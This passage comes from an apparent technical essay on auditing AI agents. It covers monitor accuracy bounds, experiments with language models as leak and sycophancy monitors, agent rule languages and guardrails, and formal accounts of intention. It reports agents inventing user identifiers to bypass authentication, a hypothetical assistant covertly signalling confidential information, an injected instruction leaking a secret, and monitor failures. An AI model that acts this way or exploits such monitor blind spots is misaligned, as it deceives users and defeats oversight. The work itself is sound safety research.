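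A slightly more careful formula, which assumes equal rates when calculating the false-alarm threshold, gives 388 runs per condition, so the auditor needs about 390 for each, or 780 in all. On average, the assistant offers 10 in 195 runs of one kind and 234 of the other. The auditor raises the alarm if the two counts differ by more than about 27.

The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so detecting a difference of size e takes on the order of 1/e² runs. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs.

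| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | about 20 |
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |
| 50% and 60% | about 390 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,600 |
| 50% and 51% | about 39,000 |

These numbers are for one request, one pattern of free hours and one pair of reasons. Ten slots can form 1,024 patterns, and testing each separately would take about 800,000 runs. At 5% significance, these tests would also raise about 51 false alarms against a perfectly discreet assistant, unless the auditor made each test stricter. Pooling the patterns saves runs but can hide a dependence that raises the rate in some patterns and lowers it in others.

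The number of runs needed also grows with the number of possible outputs. Xu cites a known result that, if the auditor knows neither distribution in advance, the necessary number of runs is proportional to the larger of m^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and m^(1/2)/ε². Here m is the number of possible outputs, and ε is the sum of the absolute differences between each output's probabilities under the two distributions. With ε = 0.2, going from ten possible offers to a million possible messages multiplies the necessary number of runs by roughly a thousand.

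An auditor can often stop early by using a sequential test, as Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019) do in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*. After each run, the test compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far, and it ends once one explains them sufficiently better than the other. The test assumes that the true rate lies outside an indifference region, which is a range around the threshold. Without this assumption, a rate extremely close to the threshold could keep the test going almost indefinitely. In practice, someone has to decide which differences are too small to matter, just as someone has to choose ε in differential privacy.

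The words "any two reasons" are harder to check by sampling. An assistant might treat every confidential entry alike except interviews for one particular job, and an auditor who samples reasons at random could miss that case. Ahmadian and Torfah use standard results about averages to estimate a probability, but extreme value theory to estimate the largest difference. They describe research on statistical methods for quantitative hyperproperties as still "in its infancy".

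### How much one trace can tell

Reviewers often have to judge a single log, with no chance of the request being run again. That log may still contain statistical evidence, and Xu derives a limit on how useful it can be. The limit applies to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the rate at which the reviewer approves compliant traces and the rate at which the reviewer blocks violating ones. A reviewer who blocks everything scores 50%, the same as one who decides by coin toss.

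1. Let P₀ be the distribution of traces from compliant executions and P₁ the distribution from violating ones. Let A be the set of traces that the reviewer approves.
2. The balanced accuracy is ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)], which equals ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].
3. The total-variation distance TV(P₀, P₁) is the largest value that P₀(S) − P₁(S) takes for any set S of traces. Hence

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

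A reviewer reaches this limit by approving exactly the traces that are more likely under P₀ than under P₁. Deciding some cases at random does not help, because the reviewer's performance is then an average over reviewers who decide every case by a fixed rule.

On mornings with a confidential entry at 9, the fair-coin assistant offers 10 and 11 equally often, and the loaded-coin assistant offers 11 nine times out of ten. The distance between the two distributions is 0.4, so a reviewer who sees only single offers cannot average more than 70% accuracy across the two assistants. Blocking every offer of 11 reaches that limit, since it approves 50% of the fair-coin assistant's compliant offers and blocks 90% of the loaded-coin assistant's offers.

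This does not conflict with the single-trace argument, which assumes no false alarms and no knowledge of the rest of the system. The reviewer here knows both distributions and wrongly blocks half the compliant offers, so an offer of 11 is evidence of a leak but does not prove one. Xu also warns that the logical impossibility does not imply that the distance is zero. The impossibility holds for every trace, but the distance depends on which compliant and violating systems one compares.

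Balanced accuracy can overstate how useful a reviewer is when breaches are rare. If one offer in a hundred comes from the loaded-coin assistant, the reviewer who blocks every 11 is right about fewer than 2% of the offers blocked.

The bound also explains why every test needs on the order of 1/e² runs. One can treat the k runs in each condition as one large observation. Xu shows that for rates near one half that differ by e, the distance between the compliant and violating versions of this observation is at most about e√k. With e = 0.1 and four runs per condition, the distance is at most about 0.2, so even an auditor who knows both candidate rates in advance cannot be right more than about 60% of the time. Reaching 90% takes at least about 60 runs per condition.

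### What a second run adds

Xu tested language models as monitors on tasks where the bound is known exactly. In these tasks, several customers share a service. A customer asks for a piece of personal data, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives either that customer's data or someone else's. The monitor then approves or blocks the response.

For each of 40 kinds of data, Xu prepared four interchangeable values. A program drew two of them and tossed a fair coin to decide which customer got which. The value shown therefore has the same distribution whether or not the assistant leaked it (the total-variation distance is zero), so no monitor that sees only the response can beat 50% on average.

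In some conditions, the monitor also received a second execution of the same request, with different data for the other customer. An answer that changes between the two executions came from that customer's data. Some monitors also received a rule to block if the stated values differ and approve if they are identical. The table gives the average balanced accuracy.

| What the monitor has | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
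|---|---|---|
| One trace | 50.5% | 50.4%, using an imagined second run |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One trace and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

The first two rows cover nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the last row covers six. None of them was among the strongest models when Xu's paper appeared in September 2026. A stronger model could not do better when given one trace, but it might do better when given a pair of traces and no rule.

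Imagining a second run gave the monitor no new information. The imagined value matched the real one in 1.2% of cases, while random guessing among four values would have matched in 25%. Usually the model repeated the value it had already seen, found no difference and approved. When Xu allowed the models to answer that they could not verify the response, which was the only correct answer, they did so 12.6% of the time.

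Models also missed evidence that a single trace did contain. In another experiment, some leaked values were of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. The share of such leaks equals the total-variation distance, so Xu could raise the bound from 50% to 100% by increasing that share. When all leaks were of this kind, a twenty-line program scored 100%, but the nine models averaged 60.9%. Adding an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the distance was zero, the same instruction made no real difference (50.3% without and 49.2% with), which is consistent with the bound.

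Xu repeated the main experiment with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's view whatever it is. Seven monitors judged responses to 40 claims. Each response agreed with the user, but an honest model also agrees when the user is right, so the transcript alone was not enough to tell whether the model was honest or sycophantic. In the second run, the user took the opposite view, which an honest model contradicts, while a sycophantic model changes its verdict to agree.

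Models scored 49.6% with one trace and 50.2% with an imagined second run, similar to the earlier results. They scored 80.6% with two executed runs and 83.9% when the rule was added, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on the leak task, stayed at 50% even with both runs and the rule. GPT-4o fell from 99% to 89% when given the rule. Operators who have tested a monitor on one requirement therefore can't assume that it works on another, even if both need the same kind of comparison.

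Longer sessions gave similar averages, with the pair and the rule together reaching 86.3% at 16 turns. But as sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, two of the seven models lost up to 39 points while the others stayed level or improved. Xu also tried responses from real server software with a known flaw. On these, the pair and the rule scored 92.6% according to the main text and 91.1% according to the appendix, which describes the second run differently.

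The study is a single-author preprint that uses synthetic conversations. It tests two requirements, and Xu acknowledges that extending the results to others, such as whether a model underperforms on purpose, is only an analogy. The effect of a single added instruction also suggests that the scores depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

Xu reports a serious mistake in an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the values were written by hand. In 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance by blocking large values. Two advanced language models had checked the benchmark and found no domain among the 40 in which a single trace could reveal the leak. Correcting the mistake overturned three of Xu's findings. For example, monitors with the true value and no rule had seemed to reach 90%, but they scored 68.2%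 on the corrected benchmark. The final version therefore uses a coin toss, which makes the two distributions equal by construction.

### Choosing what to compare

Two runs of a language model rarely produce the same text, so a monitor must compare something narrower than the full text or it will block nearly every response. Xu had the assistant reword its answers freely and told monitors to compare only the stated value across k runs. This comparison misses a leak only if the other customer's value happens to be the same in all k runs. With four possible values and two runs, the values match a quarter of the time, so a perfect monitor would score 87.5%. The models averaged 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight.

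A narrow comparison misses leaks elsewhere in the response. Xu added a second detail, mentioned in passing, that could also come from the other customer's data.

| What the monitor compares | Leaks caught in the requested value | Leaks caught in the passing detail | Clean responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested value | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Any difference at all | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

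A small model shows why the tradeoff is hard to avoid with one pair of runs. Suppose a response has m parts, a leak is equally likely to affect any of them, and each part also varies harmlessly between runs with probability q. A monitor that compares s parts, and blocks if any of them differs, has balanced accuracy

½ [1 + (s/m)(1 − q)^s].

Comparing more parts raises s/m, the chance of covering the leak, but lowers (1 − q)^s, the chance that a clean pair passes. With twenty parts and q = 0.1, comparing nine or ten works best but gives only about 59%. Reducing q helps much more, and a monitor can do this by comparing meanings instead of wording, so that "10 o'clock" and "ten in the morning" count as the same offer.

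Pandey and colleagues faced this problem when they audited Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling assistant. They kept the free and busy hours fixed and changed only the hidden reason. They alternated between the two conditions and registered their plan in advance. They also required the assistant to share times in most runs, since an assistant that refuses to answer would seem discreet without being tested.

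Their first analysis found a statistically significant difference between the conditions that persisted across random seeds. When they read the outputs, they saw that the assistant had offered the same hours in both conditions. The analysis used a program that counted a certain word, and it had picked up a difference in phrasing. Collecting more data would only have made this false result look more certain.

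After correcting the comparison, they found no violation in 80 episodes. If violations occur independently at rate p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)⁸⁰, which is below 5% when p exceeds 3.7%, so the 95% upper bound is 3.7% per episode. In two other tests of the same model, which did not compare runs, they found no failures in ten episodes each, which rules out only rates above 26% at the same confidence level.

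The 3.7% bound applies to the situations tested and to violations that can be counted episode by episode. It is less informative about a small shift in how often the assistant offers each hour. The paper does not specify whether the 80 episodes are pairs or single runs, but even with 80 runs in each condition, the test described earlier would detect a change from 50% to 60% only about a quarter of the time.

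The corrected result also depends on a judgment about which differences matter. Pandey and colleagues compare the hours offered, any reason or label attached, the level of detail and the recipient, but not the wording. If the word that misled their first analysis appeared in messages to colleagues, and its use did vary with the hidden reason, an attentive colleague could have learned something from it. Whether that would count as a leak depends on what the user meant to keep private.

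## Instructions about one action, one run and several runs

People who write rules for agents often call a rule "global" when checking each action separately is not enough to enforce it. Checking some of these rules requires the record of a whole run, while checking others requires comparing runs. Three instructions to the scheduling assistant show the difference.

- **"Write only to colleagues."** Each message has a recipient, so a guard can judge it alone.
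- **"Share at most three days of my calendar."** A guard has to add up what the assistant shares over a whole run.
- **"Don't let the hours you offer depend on why I am busy."** This is the rule that runs A and B break together.

A rule about single actions amounts to a list of allowed actions, and a run complies exactly when every action in it is on the list. The three-day limit cannot be written this way. Suppose one run shares Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and another shares Thursday and Friday. Both comply, so the list would have to include all five disclosures, but a run that makes all five breaks the limit. The test for relational requirements is similar, but it combines acceptable runs into an unacceptable system.

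The boundary between the first two kinds depends on what the guard stores. A guard that keeps a running total of the days shared can enforce the limit by checking each new action against that total. By the single-trace argument, no record of the current run is enough to enforce the third instruction, unless false alarms are acceptable or the guard has more information about the assistant.

What counts as a run also matters. Suppose a user sets a budget of $500 a month, and the agent starts a new run for each purchase. The purchases can exceed the budget together even if each one is under $500. If we treat the month as one long execution, its log shows whether the agent stayed within budget. The longer log helps less with the rule about reasons. It may contain two matching requests that the assistant treated differently, but the rule also covers requests that nobody made that month.

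### Sorting ordinary instructions

The table takes a run to be one task from start to finish.

| Instruction | What it takes to show a breach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Never email anyone outside the company." | one action | Each message names its recipient. |
| "Refund only to the card the customer paid with." | one action | A guard that can look up the order can judge each refund alone. |
| "Confirm who the customer is before you open an order." | one run | The same two actions comply in one order and not in the other. |
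| "Read every file back after you write it." | one run | Whether a write was acceptable depends on what follows it. |
| "Spend at most $500 on this trip." | one run | Three bookings of $200 are each within the limit, but together they exceed it. |
| "Share at most three days of my calendar." | one run | The limit applies to the total. |
| "Don't let the hours you offer depend on why I am busy." | two runs | Each offer is a free hour, and only the comparison shows the dependence. |
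| "Give equally qualified applicants the same answer." | two runs | If each run handles one applicant, a refusal may look wrong only beside an acceptance. |
| "Keep the average wait over all customers under a minute." | all runs | Fast runs elsewhere can make up for slow ones. |
| "Do not favour our own products." | depends on the reading | A fixed ranking rule needs one run, but a ban on brand influence needs two. |
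| "Use the records only for billing." | depends on the reading | Opening a record is one action, but its influence on other work may show only between runs. |

The last two instructions are hard to classify because each can mean several things. Suppose a shop's assistant compares two kettles with the same price and rating, and lists the shop's own kettle first. The shop could make its instruction precise in at least three ways.

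The shop could tell the assistant to follow the catalogue order whenever price and rating are equal. Anyone with the catalogue can check this on one list, but the rule would also forbid an impartial assistant from breaking ties in another way. Or the shop could require that swapping the brand names leave the order of the kettles unchanged. Checking this takes a second run with the names swapped. If the other kettle, now labelled as the shop's own, moves to the top, the label made the difference. Finally, the shop could limit the rate at which its own products come first, but an impartial assistant could break this rule if the shop's products happened to be better.

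"Use the records only for billing" could mean that the agent may open a record only during a billing task. A guard that knows the current task can check each access alone. The instruction could also forbid the agent to copy anything from a record into other messages, which data-flow tracking can check on one run. But suppose a customer writes that an invoice is wrong and asks when an engineer can visit. The agent opens the payment record to correct the invoice and sees that the customer often pays late. It then offers Friday, although it would have offered Tuesday to a punctual customer. Both checks pass, because the agent opened the record for a billing task and copied nothing from it into the reply. Showing the record's influence takes a second run with a different payment history.

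### What specification languages for agents express

Most current languages for writing rules about agents cover instructions about one action and instructions about one run. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language with the operators Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists, which all refer to events in one trace. An event records the tool the agent called, the arguments, the output, and selected facts about the tool's state just before the call.

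Kamath and colleagues give the example of a shop assistant that must confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. The formal rule requires an earlier, successful identity lookup that returned the order's owner. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera, and an agent under an existing guardrail opened the order and disclosed its details without confirming who was asking. Their system, Agent-C, uses a solver to check whether the trace would still comply if the proposed call were added. If it wouldn't, Agent-C has the model generate another call.

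He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, separate rules about actions from rules about runs explicitly. A "tool contract" constrains a single call, for example by requiring a positive payment amount. A "policy specification" constrains the sequence of calls. For an airline agent that may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not already flown any of its flights, the specification is essentially

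∀c ∃c′. c′ comes before c, concerns the same reservation, and returned "true",

where c ranges over cancellations and c′ over checks for flights already flown. The quantifiers look like those of HyperLTL, but here the variables stand for calls within one trace, whereas ∀π ∃π′ refers to whole traces. Another specification requires that the amount of a refund come from an earlier lookup of the reservation.

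The agent in Soteria first writes a plan with branches for different circumstances, and a verifier checks every path through the plan before the agent calls any tool. This gives what He et al. call "global foresight", which matters for rules about later actions, such as reading a file back after writing it. A guard that only blocks calls can't make the agent perform the later read, but the verifier can reject a plan that omits it. The verifier still judges each path separately, so it checks whether all the plan's traces satisfy a trace property.

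The same is true of other recent systems, even when their descriptions mention whole executions or all traces:

- *Sapien* (2026) permits a tool call only if the calls so far, together with the new one, form the beginning of an allowed sequence.
- *AgentLTL* (2026) applies one language both to finished traces and to agents as they run.
- The policies in *VIGIL* (2026) judge a whole execution, including the order of its actions.
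- *Tether* (2026) aims to prove that a policy keeps certain facts true on all traces of any length. This is a claim about every trace separately, like the proof about Euclid's algorithm.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 30 temporal-logic properties for multi-agent systems. One requires that no agent invest money before another agent has calculated the risk, and a second requires that every request eventually receive a response.

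*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) is an exception, because its definition of security compares pairs of an agent's runs with pairs of a reference system's runs. Suppose the reference system reads one guess at a secret number and replies whether the guess is right. An injected instruction makes the agent also send the number. For any two different secrets that both differ from the guess, the reference system gives the same reply, but the agent's messages differ, so the agent leaks information that the reference system does not.

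*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for agents. It defines a safety property as a temporal-logic formula that the finite trace of one plan satisfies or breaks. Temporal logic is the most common formal basis in the studies, used in 13 of them. The review contrasts "action-level" with "task-level" safety, but both concern single runs. It measures task-level safety as the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly with a compliant plan.

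### What these systems guarantee

Rules about one run prevent many real failures. When Agent-C enforced such rules, the share of tasks that complied rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed more tasks, because Agent-C looks for a compliant alternative instead of only blocking violations.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and computer work. Every Soteria run complied, while no other method exceeded 93% compliance on any benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks correctly and compliantly, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Most of the improvement in compliance came from a monitor that checks each call as the agent runs. With verified plans but no monitor, only 80% of airline runs complied for one model and 58% for another,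 because some plans were only partly verified and agents sometimes departed from their plans.

The "100%" applies to the formulas that someone has written, 98 in total across Soteria's three benchmarks. The guarantee also assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models correctly preserved the meaning of planning problems only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time when translating them into a formal language.

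Blocking bad actions may also leave the agent unable to do its job. In one study reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this and most of their other main findings as very low, since each rests on one or two studies.

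The trace must also contain what the rule refers to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests such rules on recorded runs and notes that the more discriminating rules depend on trace content that an attacker may be able to write.

### Five concerns about authorization

Pandey and colleagues divide what a user authorizes into five concerns.

| Concern | What the rule requires | Runs needed to show a breach |
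|---|---|---|
| Intent | Actions stay within the user's task. | one |
| Provenance | Outputs do not come from untrusted sources or other domains in forbidden ways. | one |
| Consent | Disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both singly and in total. | one |
| Delegation | The agent uses authority that someone passed on to it only after a fresh check. | one |
| Purpose | What the agent discloses depends only on information that the purpose allows it to use. | two |

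"Intent" is narrower here than in everyday speech. An agent breaks this rule if, for example, it forwards a document to an outsider because an instruction hidden in the document told it to. The forwarding appears in the log, and the rule applies whatever led the agent to do it.

A provenance rule can be checked on a single run only if it is about the path that data took. A rule that labelled data must not influence an output is relational, meaning that it compares several runs. Data-flow tracking can enforce a stricter rule on one run, but it raises some false alarms.

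Pandey and colleagues split the five concerns into eight classes of violation and compared six guardrail designs. By their count, asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of the classes, and the two most elaborate designs covered seven. All six missed the relational purpose violations because none compares runs. The researchers assessed the guardrails from their published designs and did not run them. Dividing the concerns into different classes would change the counts, but all six designs would still miss these purpose violations.

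### When a purpose limit is relational

The purpose limit has the form of the permitted-view rule for noninterference, applied to the parts of a disclosure that matter to the user. Pandey and colleagues prove exactly when such a limit is relational:

A purpose limit is relational exactly when two conceivable runs have the same task and the same permitted view but different disclosures.

1. Suppose there are two such runs, a and b. As with rule R, each run complies alone but the two together do not, so the limit is relational.
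2. Suppose there are no such runs. Then no pair can break the limit, and every system complies. The limit is equivalent to the trace property that contains all traces, which forbids nothing.

For the scheduling assistant, the permitted view is the list of free hours. If 10 and 11 o'clock are both free, the list doesn't determine which one the assistant offers, so the hidden reason could influence the choice, as in runs A and B.

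The rules about intent, provenance, consent and delegation may already determine what a run discloses, given its task and permitted view. In that case, any system whose runs all obey those rules also respects the purpose limit, and checking each run by itself is enough. If instead two runs obey those rules and have the same task and permitted view but different disclosures, the whole policy is relational, by the same argument as in step 1.

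The table applies when 10 and 11 are the only free hours and the task also fixes everything else that matters about the message, including the recipient and the level of detail.

| What the task tells the assistant to offer | Possible offers | Is it enough to check each run? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one free hour | 10, or 11 | no |
| The earliest free hour | 10 | yes |
| All free hours, in order | 10 and 11 | yes |

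A user who wants to check the assistant from a single log can therefore choose one of the last two instructions, but the assistant could then no longer choose between free hours to suit the people who have to attend.

The assistant keeps this freedom when it may use more information. Even if its offers may depend on the entire calendar, the limit is still relational, because it forbids choosing them by coin toss.

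### Nine judges of single actions

Pandey and colleagues tested whether language models would notice a purpose violation. They gave nine models a scheduling assistant's actions one at a time. The assistant collected the calendar data, summarized it and reported an offer. Each pair of runs, like runs A and B, differed only in the hidden reason and the offer. The ten scenarios varied in their hours, reasons and wording, and each model judged every scenario three times.

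| What each model judged | Cases blocked or flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Single actions from the violating pair | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Single actions from a harmless pair with equal offers | 0 for seven models, 1 for Kimi-K2.6, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| One action that openly forwards data to an outsider | 30 for all nine |
| Both runs of the violating pair together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

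The third row shows that the models did not approve everything. Kimi's three blocks are weak evidence that it detected the violation, since it also blocked an action in a harmless pair. Llama's result shows that a model can miss the violation even with all the evidence it needs.

The experiment has no row for harmless pairs that the models saw together. A model that flagged every pair would also score 30, so the last row does not show how many false alarms a model would raise when it sees pairs together. The three repetitions add little variety, since they measure whether a model repeats its verdict.

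The experiment also tests judges on single actions and on two complete runs, but not on one complete run. Its results alone don't show how a judge would do there, though the single-trace argument covers that case.

### A limit on total disclosure

Pandey and colleagues studied a violation that can be detected from one complete run. They gave an agent based on Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. Each disclosure was permissible by itself, but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent performed the task 60 times under each of three conditions.

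| Guard | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Keeps a running total and blocks any action that would exceed the limit | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. Checking each action against the purpose did not help because every disclosure served the purpose, and only the total was too large.

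A working guard that blocks any action over the limit should produce this zero, and Pandey and colleagues present it as confirmation that their implementation works. The guard blocked nothing in 60 runs of each of two harmless control tasks, so at 95% confidence it would wrongly interfere in fewer than 5% of runs of either task. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so how often the problem occurs depends on the model.

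A running total cannot detect the purpose violation, however, because the assistant shares the same amount, one free hour, in both run A and run B.

### Who chooses the permitted view

Whoever decides what the permitted view contains can easily leave something out. Suppose the confidential interview at 9 o'clock is across town and the user can't be back by 10, so the assistant offers 11. It would have offered 10 if the user had instead had an ordinary meeting in the office at 9. An auditor whose permitted view contains only free and busy hours will report a violation, but the user may well have wanted the assistant to allow for travel time. One might object that the purpose limit therefore reflects the auditor's guess about what the user meant.

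Pandey and colleagues concede that choosing the view for a realistic task can take substantial human judgment, but argue that their impossibility result does not depend on choosing well. A different view changes which disclosures count as violations, and so what an auditor reports. Under any view, however, a guard that sees only one run cannot detect violations without false alarms, as long as the limit forbids something.

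This answers the objection to the theorem, but an auditor who compares runs still needs the right view to reach a correct verdict. Rules about single runs also take judgment to write, as the corrections to Soteria's rules show. With a relational rule, the user can at least examine a reported pair of runs. In the travel example, the user can compare the two calendars and decide whether a meeting's location should be allowed to affect the offer. If so, the location belongs in the permitted view, and the two runs no longer count as a matching pair.

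## Whether intention itself needs more than one execution

When a user decides whether travel time may affect the offers, the intention is the user's own. Other instructions concern the assistant's intentions, such as "Don't choose hours in order to tell colleagues about my interviews." Pandey and colleagues' notion of "intent" does not cover these instructions, because an assistant can stay within its task and still choose hours for a bad reason.

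### The argument

What a user intends can take any form. "Write only to colleagues" states an intention of the user, and a single message can show a breach, so some task intentions need only one execution. It is more plausible that constraints on the agent's own reasons always need several. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Whether an agent acted for a given reason depends on what it would have done in other circumstances.
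2. One trace does not determine what the agent would have done in other circumstances.
3. Whether a trace meets a trace property depends on that trace alone.

The conclusion is that no constraint on an agent's reasons is a trace property.

The premises do not quite establish this. Even if no run reveals the reason behind an offer, every assistant that acts for the forbidden reason might also have some other run that no compliant assistant could produce, and that run alone would show that it breaks the constraint. The argument therefore needs an assistant that breaks the constraint even though each of its traces could also come from a compliant assistant. If there is one, the constraint cannot be a trace property, for the same reason as in Coenen and colleagues' proof about the two machines with a light.

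### Acting in order to bring something about

The philosopher Michael Bratman linked intention to planning in 1987. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) draw on his work in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* and treat an intention as a state of the world that the agent plans towards. They argue that an agent with limited resources has to plan to reach a goal.

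Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention directly in terms of alternatives, as the first premise requires. They propose, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome. They assume that the agent assigns a utility to each way things could turn out and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which lets them calculate what it would have done.

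Whether someone intends an outcome depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would pay the same and please his parents instead. Compared with not working at all, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

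Whether someone intended an outcome can also depend on which variables the model uses. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting a man stops it before it reaches five other people. If the model has one variable for the collision and another for the man's death, the person intended the collision but not the death. If a single variable stands for both, the person intended the death. Even someone who knew every possible execution would have to make these choices before reaching a verdict.

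Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a similar definition, which in its simplest form is:

An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent, provided that the other action were also sure to cause the outcome.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would not light the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were bound to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

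Ward and colleagues' full definition also corrects what they see as a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, under which an agent can intend outcomes it cannot influence. Suppose a video app earns more the longer people watch, and some users fall asleep with it running. The app cannot make anyone fall asleep, but since sleeping users are the best outcome for it, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that it intends people to watch only when they are asleep.

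### Two assistants with the same habit

In run B of the scheduling example, a confidential interview takes up the 9 o'clock slot, and the assistant offers 11 although 10 is also free. Two different assistants could do this. Both value an early meeting, so offering 10 is worth 1 to each. The considerate assistant also places a value of 3 on the user resting after an interview. The signalling assistant doesn't value the rest, but places a value of 3 on the colleague finding out about the interview. Offering 11 achieves both outcomes, because it gives the user an hour's break and the colleague has noticed the habit and can infer the interview from it.

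| Offer | Value to the considerate assistant | Value to the signalling assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, if the user would get a rest anyway | 4 | 1 |
| 10, if the colleague would find out anyway | 1 | 4 |

By Ward and colleagues' definition, the considerate assistant intends to give the user a rest, because an offer of 10 would be worth 4, which is more than 3, if it also guaranteed time for a rest. This assistant does not intend to inform the colleague, because an offer of 10 would still be worth only 1 if the colleague found out anyway. The signalling assistant intends to inform the colleague but does not intend to give the user a rest.

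Run B's log fits either assistant, because the two behave differently only in unusual circumstances. If the calendar shows that the interview will take five minutes, the considerate assistant offers 10 and the signalling assistant still offers 11. If the colleague already knows about the interview, the signalling assistant offers 10 and the considerate one still offers 11.

The instruction not to choose hours in order to tell colleagues about interviews can now take a form much like rule R:

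For any traces t and t′ whose inputs differ only in whether the colleague already knows, out(t) = out(t′).

Like R, this is a 2-safety requirement, provided that the traces record what the colleague knows. The signalling assistant is the kind of offending system needed for the argument, because it takes two logs to show that it breaks the requirement. When 10 and 11 are the only free hours, each of its logs could also come from a compliant assistant, either one that always offers the earliest free hour or one that always offers the latest.

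The considerate assistant obeys this rule but breaks R, since it reveals the interview without intending to.

An agent can also have several reasons at once. Suppose an assistant values both the rest and the colleague's finding out, each at 3, so an offer of 11 is worth 6. If only one of these outcomes were guaranteed, an offer of 10 would be worth 4, and the assistant would still offer 11. An auditor who starts from run B and guarantees one outcome at a time would therefore find no intention. Ward and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would, if guaranteed together, make another action at least as good. Here that set contains both outcomes, because guaranteeing both would make an offer of 10 worth 7. An auditor using the rule above would still detect the intention, but only from a pair of runs in which the interview is short both times. Ward and colleagues acknowledge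 that with many possible outcomes there are too many sets to check.

### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching what changes

Nobody can look up the values that a trained model assigns to outcomes. Ward and colleagues therefore also define intention by behaviour, saying that an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is guaranteed.

They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and another on levels where its position varied. On a level of the original kind, both agents run right and collect the coin, so in a recording either one appears to want the coin. When the researchers placed the coin directly in front of the first agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for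 running right. The agent trained on varied positions changed course for the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user to seek help.

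Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it had no such intention. They also suggest that it may have recognized the text from the start and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4, in which case it may have intended to instruct the user.

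We cannot choose between these explanations from the two transcripts alone, because the added sentence changed more than the outcome. The same could happen with the scheduling assistant, since telling it that the colleague already knows about the interview might also suggest that the interview is no longer confidential.

Ward and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the behavioural test agrees with their definition in terms of values. The agent must choose optimally under any change to its surroundings, and it must keep to its original behaviour only where that is strictly better. They argue that GPT-4 approximately meets the first condition, but admit it is unclear how far language models fit this description.

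### Intention as a plan the agent already has

One objection to the first premise is that an intention may be a present state of the agent, such as a plan it is carrying out. What the agent would have done in other circumstances would then be evidence of the intention, not part of it. Some AI systems store their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues note that one can read such a system's intentions from its code.

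The reply is that a stored entry counts as a plan only because of what it does. Suppose the scheduling assistant's memory contains the line "leave time to rest after interviews", but no part of the program reads it. Deleting the line would change nothing, so the assistant isn't acting on it. Calling the line a plan is therefore a claim about what would happen without it.

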